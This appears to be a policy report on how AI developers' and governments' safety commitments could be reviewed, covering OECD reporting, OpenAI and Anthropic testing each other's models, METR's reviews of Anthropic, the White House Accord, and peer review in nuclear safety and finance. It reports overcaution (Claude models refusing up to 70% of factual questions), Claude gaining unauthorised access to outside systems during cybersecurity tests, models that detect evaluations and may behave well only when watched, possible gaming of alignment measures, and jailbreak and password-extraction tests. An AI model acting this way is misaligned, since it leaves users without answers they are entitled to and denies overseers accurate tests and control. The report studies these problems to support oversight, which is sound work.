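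Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and four more appeared in November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported for the first time. The OECD's public list also includes the operator of the Paris metro and a South Korean preparatory school, which has reported twice. The list does not include Meta or xAI in either round.

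One aim of the new version was wider participation, which helps spread good habits but does less for the safety of the most advanced models, because that depends on a handful of companies. In a peer review, every member of the group has to be reviewed in turn, whereas under the new version the developers that outsiders know least about can decline to take part.

Many organisations have been slow to keep even the promise to report. When the OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, and the OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September. By 19 November, it had listed 2026 reports from only about 20 of them. Mistral had made the pledge but had no report on the list, and the only report listed for Amazon dated from October 2025. Organisations without a 2026 report may still be preparing one, since the OECD will now take account of reports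 that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. The OECD's rules allow it to remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year.

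## Checks on AI companies by rivals and outside reviewers

The Hiroshima reports have no examiners, but some AI developers have let rivals test their models or let outside experts read their internal documents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Six companies have also promised the White House they will bring in outside auditors by the end of the year.

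### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, the connection that outside developers use to run a model. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interrupted the tests. The testers could therefore do slightly more than an ordinary customer, but much less than engineers who visit a nuclear plant and question its staff.

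The results were mixed for both sides. One test checked whether a user could trick a model into revealing a password hidden in its instructions. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 kept the password secret every time. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up.

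Anthropic found that none of OpenAI's models were seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The o3 model behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

A company has little reason to publish a comparison in which a competitor's product does better, so OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing one. But the scores are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. One test where Claude did especially well reused conversations that OpenAI's testers had designed to trip up OpenAI's own models. In one of the jailbreak tests, OpenAI's automatic grader made errors, and Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for them. Government peer reviews give the reviewed side a chance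 to correct such mistakes before publication, and reviews of AI models need the same step.

OpenAI wanted to use the exercise to learn about "model propensities," the kinds of worrying behaviour a model might attempt in deliberately difficult situations. The exercise did not test any commitment, because neither company examined whether the other had run the tests its safety framework required or would have held back a model that failed them. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched a newer one, GPT-5, by the time the results came out.

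The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was also only partly a peer review, because the companies had no shared standard and made no formal recommendations that either could later check. OpenAI found that the weaknesses Anthropic had identified mostly matched its existing research priorities. OpenAI may well be right, but a company that judges its own response will often reach that conclusion.

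Neither company appears to have published a second round. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a different exercise, run by METR. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies were using internally. The exercise covered more companies and examined their internal use of AI, which a rival testing through a public API cannot observe. However, because an outsider did the examining, the companies learned less about how to review one another.

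### What a reviewer has to see

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would contain the risk. For example, if a company has promised to test its models for biological risks every six months, a compliance reviewer checks that the tests took place on time, while an adequacy reviewer asks whether they could have detected a dangerous model.

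Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports on how it carries out its policies, and operational evidence comes largely from interviews with staff. Technical evidence comes from the models, code and monitoring systems. These categories suggest roughly what a reviewer would need to check the promises in the previous section.

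| Promise | Evidence that could confirm it | What a lighter review could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or report | The document and its date | Vague wording that commits the company to little |
| Test each model before release | Dated test records, the exact version tested, and interviews with the testers | A written procedure that staff skipped under pressure |
| Protect model weights | Access logs, system settings and the results of attempted break-ins | Controls that exist only in the policy |
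| Judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | Raw results, staff disagreements, and a chance to run further tests | Unfavourable results that the company left out |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | The executives' and board's records, before the release | A decision that the company made months before the review |

An organisation chart and a policy might show implementation, but verifying compliance with most of these promises requires technical evidence or interviews, and usually both.

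Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and are mostly limited to judging a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and think the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

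No audit can currently prove that a company isn't hiding a test result or a model. Audits can still deter breaches, because a company considering one has to worry about any real chance of being caught. But the lack of proof matters for the promise to hold back a dangerous model, where a single hidden breach could cause a disaster.

Companies could also choose a review that finds out very little. In Homewood and colleagues' "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company then announces that a review took place but delays nothing. This would barely raise *p*, the chance of exposure in the first section's condition. In their "comprehensive" version, domain experts join the accountants, examine technical evidence every year and publish a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A yearly review is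 still slow for a company that releases several models a year.

Homewood and colleagues argue that reviews would improve compliance as well as measure it. They cite research from other fields in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. Staff also sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, although others may say less because a reviewer is listening.

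Anthropic had a similar experience when it prepared evidence for METR. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, containing a fourth incident, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

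Anthropic found the missing transcripts while collecting evidence for METR, so METR didn't have to find the incident itself. Having to collect evidence for someone else was useful in itself, as it was for the ministries Lehtonen watched preparing for OECD reviews. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic might have found the transcripts anyway.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped part of the company's earlier promise to pause and added regular risk reports and outside review in its place. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. The argument rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is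 very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which included material that the company had withheld from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied on that document alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

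Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe whatever its aims are. Showing that a more capable model has no dangerous aims is much harder, and they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

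Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the episode's strongest argument for letting outsiders read internal documents, because a careful reader of the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be misleading, because the agreement depends on the models staying weak enough and Anthropic is trying to make them stronger. METR's work was also closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review, since it assessed whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion but did not systematically check whether the company had kept each promise in its framework.

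METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other occasions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR took up the subject again in the autumn, when it also had extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, and even the revised threshold was open to dispute within months. Readers now at least knew that an informed outsider had doubts about the company's judgement.

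### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic improved in October. The company has started giving a METR team "employee-like access," according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic can no longer veto the publication of their conclusions.

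Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive information, and it did so extensively in the first major report under high access. That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

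METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than redacting without disclosure, because readers know what kind of evidence they are missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

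A few weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work. Outside scientists could join the debate about safety standards and judge whether the evaluators were any good, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

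Cotra also doubts that anyone can verify much yet. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra would therefore have outside investigators focus on producing new evidence. This doubt is a serious objection to reviewing a promise to keep catastrophic risk below some level, but it applies less to promises about the company's own conduct, such as running a particular test or restricting access to model weights, because a reviewer mostly has to establish what the company did.

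### The White House Accord

Both of these checks depended on companies volunteering. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is meant to extend outside review to more of the industry. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the Accord is not limited to future machines that surpass humans.

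Anthropic says companies pledged to work with independent external auditors "or evaluators," which could cover an accounting firm that checks paperwork once a year as well as a team like METR's. On 3 December the White House set a deadline for the pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

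The list is short, but it usefully includes Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both developers have so far avoided even the OECD's questionnaire, so outsiders will learn about them if they hire auditors who publish their findings. Nvidia is best known for the chips that other companies use to train their models, so an auditor there may need to examine quite different things.

The Accord is voluntary and does not set out a penalty comparable to a regulator's fine. A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will face some embarrassment, as xAI did when it missed its deadline for a safety framework. Companies will probably keep this promise more reliably than most, because outsiders can easily see whether they have hired an auditor, but hiring one does not ensure that the auditor can find problems.

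The White House's schedule also requires companies to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors could spend that month negotiating access and learning how the companies work, but until the standards exist they have little to audit against except the companies' own policies.

At the start of December, nobody outside the negotiations can yet tell whether an auditor will see test results and board minutes or only written policies. The companies have not jointly explained how independent an auditor must be, who can dismiss it, or whether it may sell the company other services. It is also unclear whether auditors must publish their findings or can give them only to the company, and what a board must do when it receives a bad finding. The answers will largely determine both *p* and *C*, the cost of exposure, as defined in the first section.

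Anthropic has gone furthest in publicly supporting review. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But it still faces pressure to stay ahead. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that it had responded to the Accord by saying that "you can't do safety from second place." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled this better, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

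### Trade secrets

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report applies more strongly if the reviewer works for a competitor, but outside reviewers can leak secrets too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a security review and later used it to access sensitive data at the American bank Capital One. An AI company's model weights could be worth far more to a thief than that data.

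Homewood and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other sensitive industries. The company can log every file a reviewer opens, keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, and divide the work so that no single reviewer sees everything. METR already does some of this. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read directly, although the auditors would have to trust the summary.

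These precautions make it safer to let a reviewer in, but they don't settle what the reviewer may publish. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a shorter version to the public. This resembles INPO's arrangement at nuclear plants, except that INPO gives the public no version of its reports.

Rivals need even less detail than regulators do. Homewood and colleagues note that reviews could help companies that make their own safeguards conditional on those of competitors. A trusted reviewer could confirm that a company has the safeguards it describes without explaining how they work. That would be enough to reassure a competitor that it isn't the only one taking on the burden.

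### Competition law

Under American and European law, competitors generally cannot agree to limit what they sell, and they can face penalties for exchanging sensitive commercial information such as future prices or release dates. If several AI developers agreed to hold back their next models until safeguards improved, a competition authority might regard the agreement as a cartel, even if the companies sincerely worried about safety. An examiner from a rival company could also learn a release date from the testing schedule.

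Competition law is a real obstacle to cooperation between AI companies, but it restricts some kinds much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published what they found, so neither needed to learn the other's plans. Sharing warnings about security threats is also fairly safe legally. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Joint decisions about when to release a model are much riskier.

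An independent reviewer can solve part of the problem by collecting each company's information separately and sharing only its conclusions. Each company would then decide for itself whether to delay. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Publishing the evidence would also help. Cotra observes that companies learn about one another's safety work mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately is so hard socially and legally. Cotra adds that an earlier private programme for sharing evidence between laboratories proved very difficult.

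Companies have a reason to exaggerate this obstacle, since it gives them an excuse not to open their files. It doesn't seem a good excuse when a review ends in published findings and leaves each company free to decide what to do.

### Reviewers who depend on the reviewed

An auditor paid by the company it audits risks losing a customer by writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and use standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want people who move between an auditor and an AI company to wait before starting the new job. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not claim to have found the best one.

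The paper also proposes a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, that might do frontier AI audits or benefit from them, so they have an interest in the field's growth, although they are also proposing stricter supervision of themselves.

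Outside reviewers can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR reports that AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens for using them. It also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and, most importantly, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

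METR publicly criticized Anthropic in May, October and November, which is evidence that it doesn't simply write what the company wants. But Gyges is right that a reviewer with no legal right of access can be only as tough as its host will tolerate. Anthropic hasn't yet had to decide whether to let METR stay after a finding that would delay an important release. The bribery group's examiners don't have this problem, because governments bound by the Convention cannot make them leave.

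Friendship is also hard to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well enough to review them and many of these people have worked together. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. An auditor with no ties to the industry might be more independent but much easier to fool. Letting outsiders see the evidence would compensate for some of this, so the redactions in METR's November report matter more than they first appear to.

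### Models that suspect a test

Unlike factory machines, AI models sometimes behave differently during an inspection, and they are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would pursue unintended aims.

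A model that considers whether it is being tested may still act exactly as it would have otherwise. But the reviewers cannot assume this, since a model that behaves well only under observation would get the same good score. In its August report, Anthropic listed this problem as a limitation and acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Cotra also worries that training may simply have taught models to do well on the published measures of alignment.

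More realistic tests should help for a while, although a better model may recognize those as tests too. Reviewers can also study what models do in ordinary work. METR's pilot in early 2026 looked at agents that companies were already using internally, and reviewers with employee-like access can read records of such use. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed in September that embedded evaluators help assess how companies train their models as well as the finished models. Regardless of how a model behaves in safety tests, training records might reveal that the company had rewarded it for passing them.

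If a model suspects it is being tested, a reviewer can still check access logs and test dates. But the suspicion matters a great deal for the promise to hold back a dangerous model, because the company has to know that the model is dangerous before the promise applies. A company could run every promised test, report the results honestly and release a dangerous model in good faith, and a reviewer would rightly conclude that it had complied.

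## Could governments review one another's AI commitments?

METR can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic gives it access. A government could pass a law giving its regulator access to every developer's files, and could fine companies that refused. Other countries would want to know whether the regulator used those powers or was lenient with companies that bring in jobs and tax revenue.

### Supervising companies and limiting the state's own projects

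A government can promise to supervise the AI companies on its territory, or to limit the AI that its own armed forces and intelligence agencies build. Other governments would find the promise about companies much easier to review.

The OECD's bribery examiners already ask whether a state polices its own companies when doing so loses the country business. AI examiners could similarly ask whether the regulator can demand a developer's internal test results, whether it employs anyone who can interpret them, whether it has ever delayed a release, and whether a minister could stop an investigation of the country's leading AI company. The examiners would read laws, budgets and case files and interview officials. They wouldn't need to learn how a company trained its model, which removes much of the worry about trade secrets.

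Military AI projects would be harder to review. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. An outsider who finds no rules cannot tell whether none exist or they are secret. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems sold only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Financial Action Task Force counts missing evidence against the country under review, but a government seems very unlikely to accept that rule for its weapons programmes.

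Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, recommend starting with civilian AI for other reasons. Companies produced the overwhelming majority of leading models in 2022, and arms control is slow and often fails. They hope experience with civilian rules will later help governments regulate military AI. Their argument would weaken if governments began to build frontier models. Starting with civilian AI also leaves a gap when a company sells the same model to a hospital and an army.

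### What governments promised at the summits

Governments have made many of their joint promises about AI at summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Governments said there that they would work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France, as Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to promote international standards, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

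A government could hardly break these promises, because one that held a single workshop on thresholds could reasonably say that it had done its part. The companies had a deadline, and outsiders could see that xAI had missed it.

The summits also had no permanent body to follow up on commitments. Belfield noted in 2024 that each host provided the secretariat for its own summit, and proposed a permanent one to pursue unfinished work and check whether companies were keeping their commitments. Hosts also choose the agenda, so a promise made at one summit could easily be forgotten at the next. France, for example, put safety and security on the agenda alongside jobs, culture and public-interest AI.

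The summits produced shared evidence, notably a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Reviewers would need something like it as a common starting point, but it assesses the technology rather than any government's conduct.

### The network of government institutes

Government AI institutes have worked together more regularly. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

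The members have tested models together. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that examined how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members took part. The United States is the only member missing from that account. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems. Both exercises were meant to improve the members' shared methods, so their findings concern models and how to test them, not how well any member supervises its companies.

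In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later the American institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), announced that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Every government pursues its interests in such a group, but peer reviewers usually claim to judge by a common standard.

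The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells independent evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, score every model's answers by the same criteria and record each change to the procedure. It also warns that evaluators learn little about what a model can do from a badly chosen prompt.

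This is sensible advice, and a future reviewer could use it to judge the quality of a regulator's tests. But the guide does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test safeguards, AI agents or a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. A decision to hold back a dangerous model would depend heavily on these omitted topics. The members plan to work on agents next.

China does not belong to the network. It has attended the larger summits, where governments share evidence and make announcements but do not run joint tests or examine anyone's conduct. There is no public sign that it takes part in a comparable exchange elsewhere, though governments could be sharing results privately. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that the United States and China could begin with standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to an incident,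 and that safety thresholds, which are harder to agree on, are better suited to like-minded countries.

### How governments review one another's nuclear safety

China, the United States and nearly every other country with a nuclear power plant review one another's nuclear safety under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Governments drew up the treaty after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It came into force in 1996 and had 98 parties by April 2026. It covers only land-based civil power plants, as Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR (2026), notes, so governments don't have to open their weapons sites or submarines to one another.

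The treaty requires parties to maintain an independent regulator and assess the safety of their plants, among other duties, but it sets no detailed technical limits and provides no penalties. Canada's regulator, the CNSC, calls it an "incentive instrument" with no inherent means of enforcement.

Governments review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety every three years, and each review takes about eight months. According to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026), governments had until September 2025 to submit national reports on how they meet their duties. Other governments had until December to send written questions, and the answers were due in March. In April the parties met in Vienna for two weeks and split into seven groups, where each country presented its report and took further questions. Each group agreed on its findings by consensus and, unlike in the bribery group,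 no rule prevented the reviewed country from blocking a report.

The written questions are the most impressive part. Governments submitted 5,481 of them and received answers to all but 79, about 96% of them on time. A government that publishes a vague account of its AI rules today faces no comparable questioning.

Participation was less consistent. Thirteen parties sent no report, though none of them operates a nuclear power plant. Eleven more sent theirs late, including China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear industries. Thirty-three asked no written questions. By the time of the meeting, only 12 had posted their reports on the public website of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which hosts the meetings. The agency publishes the others 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects.

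The groups' findings were mild, with 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. Switzerland, for example, received praise in four areas and one challenge, to secure enough technical experts for the long term, according to its regulator, ENSI (2026). The parties also acknowledged that different groups had judged countries differently, despite new checklists meant to prevent this.

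A government can also invite the IAEA to send a team of foreign experts to inspect its regulator or a power plant. These missions can compare a national report with actual practice on site, but a government with something to hide can choose not to invite one.

### What the nuclear reviews achieved

In 2010 Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed the 64 governments then taking part in the treaty. The 32 that answered operated 92% of the world's reactors, and nearly all of them said the treaty had helped strengthen nuclear safety (GAO, *Nuclear Safety*, 2010). Representatives of China and Pakistan said it had influenced their countries' decisions to make nuclear regulators more independent. The United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with its plant operators after other governments raised the subject.

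These examples suggest that questions from peers can start a useful discussion or help a regulator gain independence. But the respondents, like the delegates in Jongen's bribery survey, were judging a process they took part in. Half of the respondents said the lack of performance measures limited the treaty's usefulness. About two-thirds opposed letting the public observe the meetings because they thought confidentiality made governments more open.

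Less than a year after GAO published its survey, three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Japan had asserted in its 2010 national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS." In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015) recounts this claim and writes that, in hindsight, Japan seems to have fallen short of the treaty's requirements on choosing safe sites and keeping the regulator independent. Čavoški (2013), in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, also identifies the regulator's lack of independence as a major deficiency.

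Peer review cannot be expected to prevent every accident, but visiting officials can examine a regulator's independence, and this was one of the subjects the parties valued most. The way they organised the groups may not have helped. GAO reported that the six countries with the most reactors, including Japan, the United States and France, were never in the same group. They could send one another written questions, but they did not question one another face to face in their groups. If AI reviewers copied this arrangement, the United States and China would be in different groups, and few of the other governments would have experience of supervising a frontier developer.

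After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's missions and safety standards compulsory. China, India and the United States refused because they saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland then proposed an amendment with specific safety targets for old and new reactors. American officials feared they would have to close older plants, and in 2015 the parties settled for a statement that was not legally binding.

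Hibbs concludes that the treaty may well have raised safety standards but that its success "can't really be quantified." The failed amendment also shows that governments gain little from a treaty if they will accept only mild duties. The treaty obliges them to report and to answer for their reports, but some ignore even these duties. An AI review without a treaty would lack this obligation, but it would not lose a power to punish, because the treaty has none.

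International conflict can also disrupt a technical review. In April 2026 Russia tried to report on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which it occupies. Britain objected in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that this risked undermining "the integrity of the entire peer review process." The parties still completed the review and adopted a common summary, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI review to include both the United States and China.

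### An AI version of the Financial Action Task Force

Questions alone may not persuade a reluctant government, so several proposals add an economic incentive. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar suggests that the G7 build on the code of conduct behind the OECD's Hiroshima reports. The Task Force also began with the G7 and now includes China. A similar body for AI could agree on standards, send examiners to member countries and publish a list of those with weak supervision, all without a treaty.

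The penalty would be much harder to reproduce, because AI has no equivalent of the banks that are wary of grey-listed countries. Shankar suggests limiting access to advanced AI or cloud computing in countries that use AI in risky ways, but acknowledges that the G7 would first have to align its policies. That penalty would also fall mainly on countries that rent their AI from abroad. The United States and China, where the leading developers are, have their own models and data centres.

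### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its frontier developers, their largest training runs and big data centres. The organisation would check whether the country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

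Aviation already has a similar arrangement. American officials assess whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its supervision falls short. This gives the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator at home.

The proposal would keep the most sensitive information within each country, because national regulators would examine the companies and the international body would examine the regulators. Small countries could ask the international body to inspect companies on their behalf. Some secrets might still leak through the standards. For example, if a company found a much more efficient way to train models, a regulator might want to lower the threshold for licensing, and explaining the change could reveal the discovery.

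Much of this could work without a treaty. The body that manages internet domain names began without one, and so did the organisation that monitors elections across Europe. Each government could recognise the certificates in its own trade laws. Trager and colleagues suggest going further and making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Members would then penalise offenders by default, without first having to find the political will, and would have to change their own laws to spare one.

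But nothing would stop a large country from leaving, and by the paper's own account, the stricter version could collapse if a few key markets left. The import ban would also be difficult to apply. Although customs officers can identify an aircraft, they can't easily tell which country's AI wrote the software in a washing machine.

### Chips as the reward

Belfield proposes a body closer to the IAEA that would monitor companies and data centres directly. Government institutes would begin by testing models and sharing results, then agree on common safeguards. Later the agency would compare companies' promises with independent findings, and eventually its inspectors might visit data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips.

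The incentive Belfield proposes is stronger than a bad mark in a report, because developers need new chips every few years to stay competitive. Very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, and most are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The institutes can cooperate without a treaty, and the United States has restricted chip exports without one since 2022. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start a register of chip owners.

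Inspections would need firmer consent, since a government could otherwise turn the inspectors away. A country would accept intrusive checks only if it expected to receive the chips promised in return, but an informal group of suppliers could withdraw that promise after an election or a trade dispute.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. China objects to the existing export controls, and the US government worries about espionage. Withholding chips also encourages smuggling and gives China a reason to make its own. Belfield judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, but access to chips becomes a weaker reward as China gets closer to it.

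Restricting access to chips or markets would not do much to discipline the United States, which is the largest supplier of AI and controls much of the chip industry. When it retreated on foreign bribery, its peers could do little about the change in policy. Its allies make essential parts and machines, but they would take a great risk by withholding them.

### What outsiders could measure

Governments would rely less on one another's word if they could check some claims by technical means. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The table lists claims that a government might make about training in its territory.

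| Claim | Possible check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| We have declared all our large data centres | Chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use | Smuggled chips, or a training run split among smaller sites |
| These chips are where we said they would be | Send each chip a coded challenge and time its reply | What the chips are computing |
| Nobody is using these chips for a secret training run | Send challenges to random chips, which can answer in time only if they are free | What the busy chips are doing |
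| We trained this model on the hardware we declared | Compare technical records of the run with the chips | Whether the model is dangerous |
| We tested this model and its safeguards work | None from a distance | Almost everything, without access to the model, test records and staff |

A reviewer could check a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a promise to train safely. Several methods for checking such a limit are still proposals, and some need security features that manufacturers would have to build into their chips.

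Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ calculations as an example of a training run large enough to need a licence. A year later, Belfield reported that governments were settling on thresholds about a hundred times higher. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations. Running a stolen copy of a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a register of the largest data centres might not reveal the thief.

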